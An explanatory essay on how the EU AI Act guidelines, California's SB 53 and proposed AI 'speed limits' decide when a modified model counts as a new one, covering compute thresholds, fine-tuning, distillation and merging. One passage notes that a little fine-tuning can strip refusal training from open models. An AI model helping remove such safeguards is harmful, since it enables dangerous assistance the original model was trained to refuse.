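# Legal tests for when a modified AI model counts as a new model

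## What counts as a modification, and what a per-generation limit is

Several AI laws attach duties to individual models, such as documenting the model, assessing its risks or publishing a report before release. But developers usually change a model after its first training. They correct it, extend it, shrink it or blend it with another, and outside companies do the same with models they can download. Lawmakers therefore need a test for when a changed model becomes a new one with duties of its own. The European Union has set out such tests in guidance on its AI Act of 2024. California put one in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and a different one in SB 53, which became law in 2025. New York's RAISE Act addresses part of the problem.

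In 2026, AI researchers and the head of a leading AI company proposed legal limits on how fast models may improve, which gave these tests another possible use. The effect of a rule that limits progress from one model to the next, or requires a wait between them, depends heavily on what counts as "the next model". No such rule appears to be in force anywhere as of December 2026, so applying the existing tests to one is a thought experiment. Their drafters wrote them with documentation and risk assessment in mind, not the pace of development.

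### Weights, pre-training and compute

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. A program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program can be short, and two quite different models may use nearly identical programs, because the differences between them come from the weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and change it.

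Before training, a model's weights are random, so its output is noise. In the pre-training run, the developer feeds in a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens. An algorithm compares each predicted token with the one that followed in the text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This run builds the model's general abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as the foundational run, which may follow smaller experiments and precede later specialisation.

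Regulators who want to put a size on all this usually count training compute. "Compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. Training compute is the amount: the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, the guidelines give a simple estimate:

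C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from adding the operations needed per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. One of the guidelines' examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" only above 10²⁵ FLOP, about 130 times as much.

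D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so 61 billion tokens read 164 times count as about 10 trillion. Where the formula does not fit, a developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts any method accurate to within 30%. If a legal test compares two such estimates, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of nearly two in the worst case.

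### Four ways to change a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more selective set of examples, such as legal contracts or well-written answers to customers. It starts from the existing weights and adjusts them. Because P stays the same, the compute used for fine-tuning, as a fraction of pre-training compute, is the ratio of the token counts. If a company fine-tunes the 3.8-billion-parameter model above on 100 million tokens, it uses about 1/33,000 of the original training compute. But the technique sets no upper limit on compute, and a company could continue training on a trillion tokens and still describe the work as fine-tuning.

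Reinforcement learning also starts from existing weights, but the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring answers instead of finished examples to imitate. The model generates attempts, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This costs more per token than ordinary fine-tuning because it involves generating the attempts as well as learning from them. Its total cost is the least predictable of the four methods, since a short run may cost very little while long runs on hard reasoning problems can cost a substantial fraction of what pre-training did.

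Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the answers or probabilities that another model, the teacher, produces. The developer does not need the teacher's weights, so a company can distil a rival's model that it can reach only through a paid interface. The student may start from random weights or from a pre-trained model. Suppose the 3.8-billion-parameter model is the teacher and generates 10 billion tokens for an already trained student of 600 million parameters. Generating the tokens takes about 7.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and training the student on them takes another 3.6 × 10¹⁹, which together is roughly 0.15% of the compute used to train the teacher.

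Merging combines the weights of two or more models. In the simplest version, the developer averages them, number by number. This tends to work only when the models share a design and, usually, a common ancestor, such as a base model from which both were fine-tuned. Averaging two models of 3.8 billion parameters each takes fewer than 10 billion operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. The merged model reuses all the training that went into the original models and adds almost none.

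Developers also combine these methods. For example, a developer might distil a large model into a small one, train the small one with reinforcement learning, and then merge several versions of the result. The European Commission concedes that techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

The amount of compute used in a modification is also a poor guide to how much the model's abilities have changed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which supports using compute as a regulatory measure, grants that fine-tuning and other work after pre-training can raise capabilities significantly. It still recommends counting only the pre-training run, because pre-training compute fits the known statistical relation between scale and performance, and because regulators would otherwise have to measure again after each round of fine-tuning. That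 seems sensible for deciding which developers a law covers. It works much less well for deciding whether an update matters, because a rule that counts only pre-training misses any update that leaves the pre-training run unchanged.

### Three questions that laws run together

Suppose a company downloads an open model, fine-tunes it for medical advice and sells access to the result. A lawyer might ask whether the result is a new model (identity), whether the company or the original developer answers for it (responsibility), and whether anyone has to assess its risks again (reassessment).

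These questions can have different answers for the same modification. When a developer uses reinforcement learning to make its own model much better at finding software vulnerabilities, the main concern is reassessing it. The developer is clearly responsible for the model, and few people would care whether the update deserves a new name. If a company lightly fine-tunes someone else's model and sells it under its own brand, there may be little to reassess because the model behaves almost as before, but customers and regulators need to know who is accountable for it.

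Official texts often use the terms of one of these questions to settle another. In its published answers to common questions about the guidelines, the European Commission moves from identity to responsibility: it writes that not every modification should count as creating a new model, and infers that those who modify models do not automatically take on a provider's duties. A company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, although it is nominally responsible for the whole model, it has to document only the modification, meaning the changes and the new training data. California's SB 53 instead regulates reassessment. It requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and this rule can apply without deciding whether the version is a new model.

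The unclear line between modified and new models does limited harm in ordinary regulation, because the label hardly matters if the right company runs the right tests. But a limit on progress between generations cannot work without a way to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

### The two parts of a per-generation limit

A per-generation limit is a proposed kind of rule that caps how much a model may gain over its predecessor and sets a minimum time between the two. Write c₁ and c₂ for the scores of two successive generations on some agreed measure of capability, and t₁ and t₂ for their release dates. The rule then requires that

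c₂ − c₁ ≤ G and t₂ − t₁ ≥ T

where G is the largest permitted gain and T the shortest permitted interval. Each part is weak alone. With only a cap, a developer could release a slightly better model every week. With only an interval, it could save up its improvements and release them in one jump. With both, progress cannot average more than G per T: a cap of 10 points and an interval of six months would allow 20 points a year.

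None of the proposals described here has both parts in this form, but several have one of them or something similar. One suggestion in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* is an agreement, backed by a new international organisation, that capability growth at the frontier be "limited to a certain rate per year". OpenAI did not specify the rate or how to measure it.

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) is far more specific, but it caps training compute, not ability. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs a year is 58% annual growth. The ceiling starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and reaches 10²⁵ in 2027. A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's compute, so a developer gains nothing by splitting one training run into a base model and a series of updates. One reader replied that a yearly cap on average benchmark scores would be better, since it would also catch gains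 from fine-tuning and cleverer methods. That proposal is close to the cap in a per-generation limit, but it applies to each calendar year instead of each generation.

Proposals for an interval are more recent and grew out of worry about AI systems that help build their successors. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, "perhaps 9". It also considered a ceiling on the capability of models used for that work, possibly measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The nine-month version looks easier to check, but it depends on when a model "finished training", and that date is open to argument if the model receives fresh reinforcement learning every few weeks.

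Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September for slowing the improvement of AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined legislation that includes speed limits. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will keep each model "that advances the frontier" out of such research for 14 days after training. These waits run from a model's training to its use in research, rather than from one release to the next, so they space out generations only indirectly. Somebody still has to decide which updates have significantly greater capabilities, or advance the frontier,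 and which are routine.

The breadth of that trigger affects how much the rule achieves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated for the AI Futures Project that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He assumed, generously by his own account, that the wait applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Amodei's wording is narrower, and a company that could class most of its updates as routine would face less delay. Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's decision to put off its next pre-training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. These are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, an interval that applied only between pre-training runs would leave most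 of the progress it was meant to slow unaffected.

Other calls for restraint don't include a cap or an interval. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay urging the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", and OpenAI's *AI policy window* asks governments for shared safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop.

### Why "resetting the clock" is ambiguous

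People who discuss such rules often ask whether a modification "resets the clock", which can mean two things. It can mean that the modified model must respect the minimum interval and that its release starts a new one, which developers have reason to dislike. It can also mean that the modified model becomes the baseline from which the regulator measures the next gain, which developers have reason to welcome.

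Under the same 10-point cap and six-month interval, suppose a developer releases a model that scores 100 in January and has a fine-tuned version that scores 106 by March. If the fine-tuned version counts as the same model, the developer can release it at once. The successor can follow in July, but it may score no more than 110 because the baseline is still 100. If the fine-tuned version counts as a new model, the developer can't release it until July or its successor until the following January, but that successor may score up to 116.

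A developer that wants to ship quickly will therefore argue that its update is the same model, while one with a large gain to release will argue that its last update was a new model. The same developer may well make both arguments a few months apart. The worst outcome for the regulator is a law loose enough to accept both. The developer could then release the 106-point version in March without a wait and a 116-point successor in July, half a year early, because the successor's gain would be counted from 106. With larger and more frequent updates, the average limit of G per T would no longer constrain the developer at all.

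A strict definition of a new model could also delay safety fixes. If every change to the weights counted as a new model, a developer that found a dangerous flaw in February would have to hold back the corrected version until July. An exemption for safety fixes would prevent that delay, but it would also give companies another category to argue over.

A ceiling tied to the calendar avoids much of this. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes a compute limit for each year that applies to every model, regardless of its name or predecessors, so the rule doesn't need to define a generation. It still needs a baseline, and the proposal fixes the start at 1 January 2022 because, if the starting level depended on when the parties signed, those who wanted a looser limit would gain by stalling. But by the author's estimate, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had already used 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a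 level the ceiling would not permit until 2029. One commenter thought that companies without a model of that size would never agree to wait six years for one, and that the ceiling would have to start from the level the technology had already reached.

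## The European Union's one-third test for outside modifiers

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This definition is harder to apply when one company trains a model and another trains it further and sells the result, since both have done some of the developing. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, says that models can be modified or fine-tuned "into new models", but the Act gives no test for when that has happened. The law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act also doesn't say who has to comply once someone has modified a model.

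The European Commission filled the gap in section 3.2 of its guidelines of July 2025. The section applies only to outside modifiers, which the Commission calls "downstream modifiers", meaning people or companies that change a model without being its original developer or acting on the developer's behalf. A developer that updates its own model falls under a much simpler rule. The Commission decided that only a minority of outside modifications should make the modifier a provider. It cited its own handbook on product law, the Blue Guide, under which an important change to a product may make it a new one.

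### A standard and an indicator

An outside modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality here means the range of different tasks the model can do competently. This is the actual standard, and a company would struggle to apply it, because nobody has defined how large a change has to be before it is significant. The Commission therefore added what it calls an indicative criterion. If C is the training compute of the original model and M is the training compute used for the modification, the modifier should expect to be a provider when

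M > C / 3

The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, and gives three reasons why the provider's duties would then make sense. Regulators, and companies that build products on the model, may need to know how it has changed. A modification that uses so much compute has probably also used a lot of new data, which raises the same copyright questions as the original training. If the original model posed a systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would alter that risk.

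These are reasons for having a threshold, but they don't explain why it should be a third instead of a tenth or a half. The Commission offers no experiment or calculation that leads to the figure. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final text with the draft that the Commission put out for consultation in spring 2025, found the fraction unchanged. The final version made explicit that the threshold applies only to outsiders and that their duties cover only the modification.

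It is also unclear how far the standard can override the indicator. The Commission uses a separate indicative criterion for whether a model is general-purpose, which is that it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission states that some models meet this criterion without being general-purpose and that others are general-purpose without meeting it. It gives examples, such as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech and so is not general-purpose. Section 3.2 includes no such statement or examples. The word "indicative" suggests that a modifier below a third could still be a provider and one above it might not be, but companies have little guidance on when either would be the case.

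### Why the threshold depends on the original model

The European Commission set the threshold as a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes 100 times as much compute for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with a billion. A fixed threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP for any modification, would have been simpler, but it would cover modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. The Commission also wanted to avoid discouraging work on small models. The threshold for small models is lower in absolute terms, but modifying them also takes less compute.

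In ordinary fine-tuning, the compute ratio equals the ratio of the token counts, so a modifier exceeds the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

So the test treats large and small models alike, as the Commission intended, but it is harder to meet for models trained on more data. For example, the annex to the guidelines lists one model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and another with 2.6 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens. To become the provider of the first, an outside modifier would have to train it on more than 12 trillion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. For the second, about 3.3 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²² FLOP would be enough. The smaller model has the higher threshold because its developer trained it on more data. The Commission does not address whether the extra training also makes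 the model harder to change, which is an empirical question.

### What the modifier then has to do

For most models, the duties are fairly light. Recital 109 of the Act limits them to the modification. The modifier must document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content, but the policy and summary need to cover only the data it used itself. This is sensible, since the modifier usually cannot find out what the original developer trained on. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A modifier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but it must still meet the copyright duties.

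If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the European Commission presumes that the modified model is as capable as the most advanced models, and the modifier takes on the duties that apply to them. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and state how much compute it used and how it calculated the amount. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Section 3.2 does not limit these duties to the modification, and it is hard to see how it could, because an ability such as helping someone attack a power grid cannot sensibly be divided between the original training and the later training.

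A modifier can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, perhaps because the extra training left the model good at only a narrow range of tasks. The modifier has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing a systemic risk and not as proof that there is none.

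On the indicator alone, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model using 33% of the original compute has no provider duties, while one that uses 34% has all of them. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue for duties that increase gradually, which would avoid such a jump but leave modifiers more to work out.

The indicator also fits badly with the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose an original model used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵, and an outsider adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The addition is 31% of the original compute, which is less than a third. If the compute behind the reused weights counts, as the annex to the guidelines prescribes, the total is now 1.05 × 10²⁵. The model has entered the systemic-risk class, but nobody counts as its new provider under the indicator. The Commission could reply that crossing the threshold is a significant change in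 systemic risk. That seems the best reading, but it relies on the general standard of significant change and sets the one-third figure aside.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Many companies fine-tune models that they can't download. The customer chooses the purpose and the data, then uploads a file of examples through an API (a programming interface that lets one company's software use another's). The developer trains the model on its own computers, keeps the new weights, and gives the customer access to the resulting version.

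According to a footnote in the European Commission's guidelines, whether the original provider or an outsider has modified the model depends on the case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. The developer usually keeps control of the weights when a customer pays for further training, which favours treating the developer as the modifier. The work would then count as the developer's own update, so the one-third test would not apply, however much compute the customer paid for. If the customer instead received a copy of the weights from the developer and trained it on its own servers, that would favour treating the customer as the modifier.

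Control of the weights is a reasonable factor to consider because whoever holds them can test the modified model, withdraw it or refuse to train it on dangerous data, while a customer with API access can do little of this. But under the footnote, control is one factor among others. In its answers on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission addresses the related question of under whose authority someone trains a model. It again calls for a case-by-case assessment, which may take the contract into account. A developer could therefore write terms that name the customer as the modifier. The Commission has not indicated how much such a clause would count when the developer still holds the weights.

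### When nobody outside knows the original compute

For a very large model, a third of the original training compute is a large amount. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 16 times the systemic-risk threshold for a newly trained model. At the chip performance the Commission assumes in one of its examples, an outside company would need about 94 million chip-hours to reach it, or 10,000 chips running for nearly 13 months.

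To apply the one-third test, a modifier must know how much compute was used to train the original model, but the provider of that model does not have to tell it. The European Commission's summary of the documentation duties lists computational resources among the things a provider must record for the authorities. Its list of what a provider must give to companies that build on the model includes items such as the architecture and the type of training data, but not compute. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can therefore obtain a figure that the modifier may lack.

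If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

| Original training compute (FLOP) | Systemic risk presumed? | One third of the original | Fallback if the original is unknown | How many times lower |
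|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 50 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | No | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 90 |
| 2 × 10²³ | No | 6.7 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² | 2 |

For the largest model in the table, the fallback reduces the 13 months of training to about eight days. A company that used 10²⁵ FLOP to modify this model would have used 2% of the original compute. It would have no provider duties if it knew the original compute, but if it did not know and could not estimate it, it would be three times over the fallback and would owe the full set of systemic-risk duties.

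The fallback threshold also jumps at the boundary between the two classes, because it is calculated from the minimum compute for each class. When an outside modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute, the threshold for modifying a model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 100 times lower than for one of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the second model used only about twice as much compute and is presumably more dangerous.

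A cautious default is reasonable when information is missing, and it gives modifiers a reason to ask for the real number. It also encourages them to make an estimate, preferably a high one, and the guidelines don't specify how rough an estimate can be before the fallback applies. This rarely matters with an open model, because anyone can count the parameters and many developers publish the number of tokens. An outsider usually knows neither for a closed model, so the fallback should matter most for fine-tuning through an API, where it is already doubtful whether the customer counts as the modifier.

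### What the ratio can and cannot measure

Even when a modifier has both numbers, the 30% margin that the European Commission allows on each leaves the ratio between them loose. Suppose a company reports a ratio of exactly one third. If it has overestimated its own compute and underestimated the original's by the full margin, the true ratio is

(0.7 / 1.3) × 1/3 ≈ 0.18

If both errors go the other way, it is

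(1.3 / 0.7) × 1/3 ≈ 0.62

A company could thus report that it used 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, which is 32%, when it had really used 2.1 × 10²⁶ on a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁶, which is 59%. Each estimate would be within the permitted margin.

This is the worst case, and in ordinary fine-tuning much of the error would cancel. A modifier that gets the number of parameters wrong makes the same mistake in both estimates, so the ratio depends only on the token counts. The errors are more likely to add up when the modifier counts its own chip-hours but takes the original model's compute from an outside estimate.

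Reinforcement learning makes the test harder to apply because the result depends on which operations count. The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, it is cumulative and includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. Suppose a model generates 100 attempts of equal length at a problem and the modifier trains it on the best 10. At 2 operations per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. The cumulative definition gives 260 units, while the narrower one arguably gives only 60, so the same modification could appear more than four times as large under the cumulative definition. Neither figure has to include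 the compute for a separate model that grades the attempts.

The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and have no rule for adding up a series of modifications. Suppose one company adds 30% to a model's training compute, a second adds 30% to the new total, and a third does the same. The final model has used about 2.2 times the compute of the original, so the three companies together have used more than the original developer did, yet none of them has reached the one-third threshold. A single company could divide its own work in the same way. A case-by-case assessment might well treat such a plan as one modification, but the one-third threshold does not determine whether it should.

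### Does compute track significant change?

The test assumes that compute is a fair measure of how much a modification changes a model. The European Commission claims only that a modification above the one-third threshold can be expected to change the model significantly. For the test to work as a filter, modifications below the threshold must also usually leave the model much as it was. The Commission gives no evidence that they do, and this is much more doubtful than its claim about larger modifications.

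DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known counterexample. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025, after training the base version of an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to work through problems in long chains of reasoning, mainly by reinforcement learning. R1 was far better than V3 at mathematics and programming. The reinforcement learning reportedly cost about 5% as much as the base model's training. That figure is approximate, but even if the true figure were six times higher, the modification would still be under a third.

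The one-third test did not apply to DeepSeek, which had made both models. But DeepSeek had published the base model's weights, so an outside company with the same method and a modest budget could have made the same modification. That company would surely have met the Commission's standard of a significant change in the model's capabilities, but it would have used far less compute than the indicator's threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute.

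One case does not show how often this happens, and early reinforcement learning for reasoning may have produced unusually large improvements for the compute it used. Still, the general point isn't controversial, and even *Training Compute Thresholds* grants it. The European Commission has observed that developers often do enough further training on a released model to market it under a new name, but it did not suggest that they typically use a third of the original compute.

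Systemic risk may be even less closely tied to compute. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken that training, sometimes without the modifier intending it. The modified model may have no knowledge that the original lacked, but it will answer dangerous requests that the original would have refused. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a practical guide on the independent website artificialintelligenceact.eu, also warns that a compute threshold may miss changes in behaviour and risk that take little compute.

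The test can also err in the other direction, by counting a model as new when it has barely changed. Such errors are less worrying, but examples are easy to construct. The annex's model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. An outside modifier who trained it on those tokens another 55 times would pass the one-third mark, but few people would expect the model to change much.

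The European Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It argues for using compute because many people modify models and need a condition they can check cheaply. The alternative, testing each model before and after modification, would be expensive for a small firm and would require agreement on which tests to use and how large a change matters. The Commission says it will keep looking for other criteria and may eventually use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

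The Commission's reasoning implies another defence. It justifies duties for large modifications partly on the ground that the original developer can't foresee their effects, which suggests that the original developer should foresee the effects of small ones. If it is common knowledge that users can strip the safeguards from an open model with a little fine-tuning, then a developer with systemic-risk duties ought to consider this before it publishes the weights. It is probably better to put this duty on the developer than on thousands of individual modifiers, many of whom no regulator would ever find. But this works less well for new capabilities, because a developer can hardly predict a training method that somebody else invents a year later, and it can't take the weights back once they are public.

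The Commission describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. In 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications might meet it, but expected more to do so as people spent more compute on modifying models. This could happen, particularly if reinforcement learning runs keep growing. But training methods also improve, so the same change can take less compute. If efficiency improves faster than compute budgets grow, fewer of the modifications that matter will meet a fixed one-third threshold. The Commission has reserved the right to change its approach.

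### Legal force and enforcement

The guidelines don't bind anyone except, in practice, the European Commission, which has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, so a modifier that ignores the test takes a considerable risk. A modifier that stays below one-third has good reason to expect that the Commission won't act against it. However, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject the one-third figure or the whole approach.

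Official texts differ on how firm the one-third figure is. The guidelines and the Service Desk answers call it indicative. In the questions and answers that accompany the guidelines, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Commission's policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions only "significant modifications" and gives no number. A small company without lawyers will probably rely on the questions and answers. But the guidelines take precedence over a summary of them, so a company that transformed a model with 5% of the original compute could not be certain that it had no duties.

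The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the date as 18 July 2025 in late August 2026 and listed no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, gives 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. These dates might suggest a revised edition, but the details it describes, such as the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, match the 2025 text. The July date looks like the right day in the wrong year. The April date is harder to explain, but it might refer to the guidelines' formal adoption, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) said would happen once the Commission had translations into all EU languages.

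The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

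The AI Office has presented this as a smaller change than it might seem. In its answers on enforcement, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and expects to do more of it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office plans to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

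According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set asked about safety, security and outside evaluation, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The briefing doesn't describe either set as directed at outside modifiers. If few modifications reach a third of the original compute, as the Commission expected in 2025, it may be some time before a real case shows how the AI Office treats a modification that uses much less compute than that but still changes the model a great deal.

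## The European Union's rule for a developer's own updates

Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and everything the developer later builds on that run is the same model. This applies regardless of how much compute the later work takes, whether it happens before or after release, and whether the developer does it or pays a contractor.

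Under Recital 114 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk should take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", so the Commission had to define when a lifecycle starts and whether an update ends it. It chose to read "model" broadly because developers constantly distil, compress and merge their models.

The European Commission started with a narrower reading. Under its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a draft from April of that year, a developer's own update could create a "distinct model" with its own documentation and risk assessment. The threshold was a third of the compute at which the rules begin to apply, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for general-purpose models and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. These amounts were fixed regardless of the original model's size, so an update that added less than 1%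 to the compute of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model could have created a distinct model. Many routine updates to the largest models would probably have qualified.

The Commission warned in the draft that this part was especially likely to change. In July it kept the pre-training run as the starting point and dropped the compute test for developers, without explaining why. As a result, the developer's later work is part of the same lifecycle and "never a new model", according to Orrick's *EU Commission Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

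The European Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the pre-training run and to keep monitoring it throughout the model's lifecycle. If later training takes the total past the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, the developer must notify the Commission. There is no higher compute threshold. A developer that has persuaded the Commission that a model above this threshold poses no systemic risk must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, as they might well after a big update.

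### The same work by an outsider

Suppose a developer trains an open model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, publishes the weights, and then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The result legally counts as the same model, and the developer updates its existing documents and risk assessment. If an outside company downloads the original weights and does the same training on the same data, it has used half the original compute. That is over the one-third threshold for outsiders, so the company should expect to become the provider of the modified model and take on the full systemic-risk duties. If the developer had hired the company to do the work, the result would have stayed within the lifecycle of the developer's model.

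A reasonable explanation for this difference is that an outsider has no duties as a provider until some test makes it one, whereas the original developer already has all of them, and a new-model test would only restart them. Clifford Chance's briefing *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) notes that even for outsiders, the Commission seems to avoid calling the result a new model and instead asks who the provider of the modified model is.

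The explanation depends on the developer's duties actually being in force, and for older models they may not be.

### The August 2027 deadline

Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring a model into compliance if they placed it on the EU market before 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply. The European Commission adds in paragraph 109 that this rule covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

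The Act defines placing on the market as making a model available in the EU for the first time. If an update built on the same pre-training run counts as the same model, releasing it is not a new placing on the market, because the developer has already made that model available. A developer that released a model in June 2025 and retrained it heavily in September 2026 would therefore appear to have until August 2027 to bring both versions into compliance.

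Clifford Chance reached much the same reading but presented it only as an argument. The firm considers the question unresolved and recommends weighing all the available guidance. In its view, a new large pre-training run would end the benefit. The Act also offers some support for a stricter reading, because the phrase "into new models" in recital 97 is not limited to changes made by outsiders. A court could decide that a developer's own update had produced a new model.

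According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, an outside modifier that crosses the one-third threshold must comply immediately, even if the original model is old. If an outsider did the September 2026 retraining, it could be fined straight away for missing documents, while the original developer would still have eleven months to write them.

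The older models include GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out before August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists all four in the systemic-risk class. GPT-5 is a less certain case. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European think tank Open Future, treats it as covered. Open Future complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published no meaningful summaries of training data for their new models. The release date and name don't show whether GPT-5 had its own pre-training run. If it did, the complaint about it is sound. If OpenAI built it on the run behind an earlier product, the later deadline is more likely to apply under the lifecycle rule.

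Developers seldom disclose which of their releases share a pre-training run, but the EU's rules have begun to prompt some disclosure. The "model dependencies" entry in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states the same about GPT-5.5. They are dated 30 and 29 July 2026 respectively, just before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The natural reading is that neither model started from the weights of an earlier release, and that OpenAI doesn't claim the 2027 deadline for them. But another reading is possible, because if every update on a run is the same model, a developer could say that an update has no "prior model" to modify.

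The European Commission doesn't require developers of older models to retrain them or remove learned data where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The developer must disclose and justify these gaps. A developer would struggle to rely on this exemption for data it added in 2026, when it knew what the Act required. The exemption concerns what a developer can no longer find out, so it doesn't necessarily cover every later update.

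The deadline matters less with each new pre-training run, and it will stop mattering after 2 August 2027, when developers will owe the duties for both old and new models.

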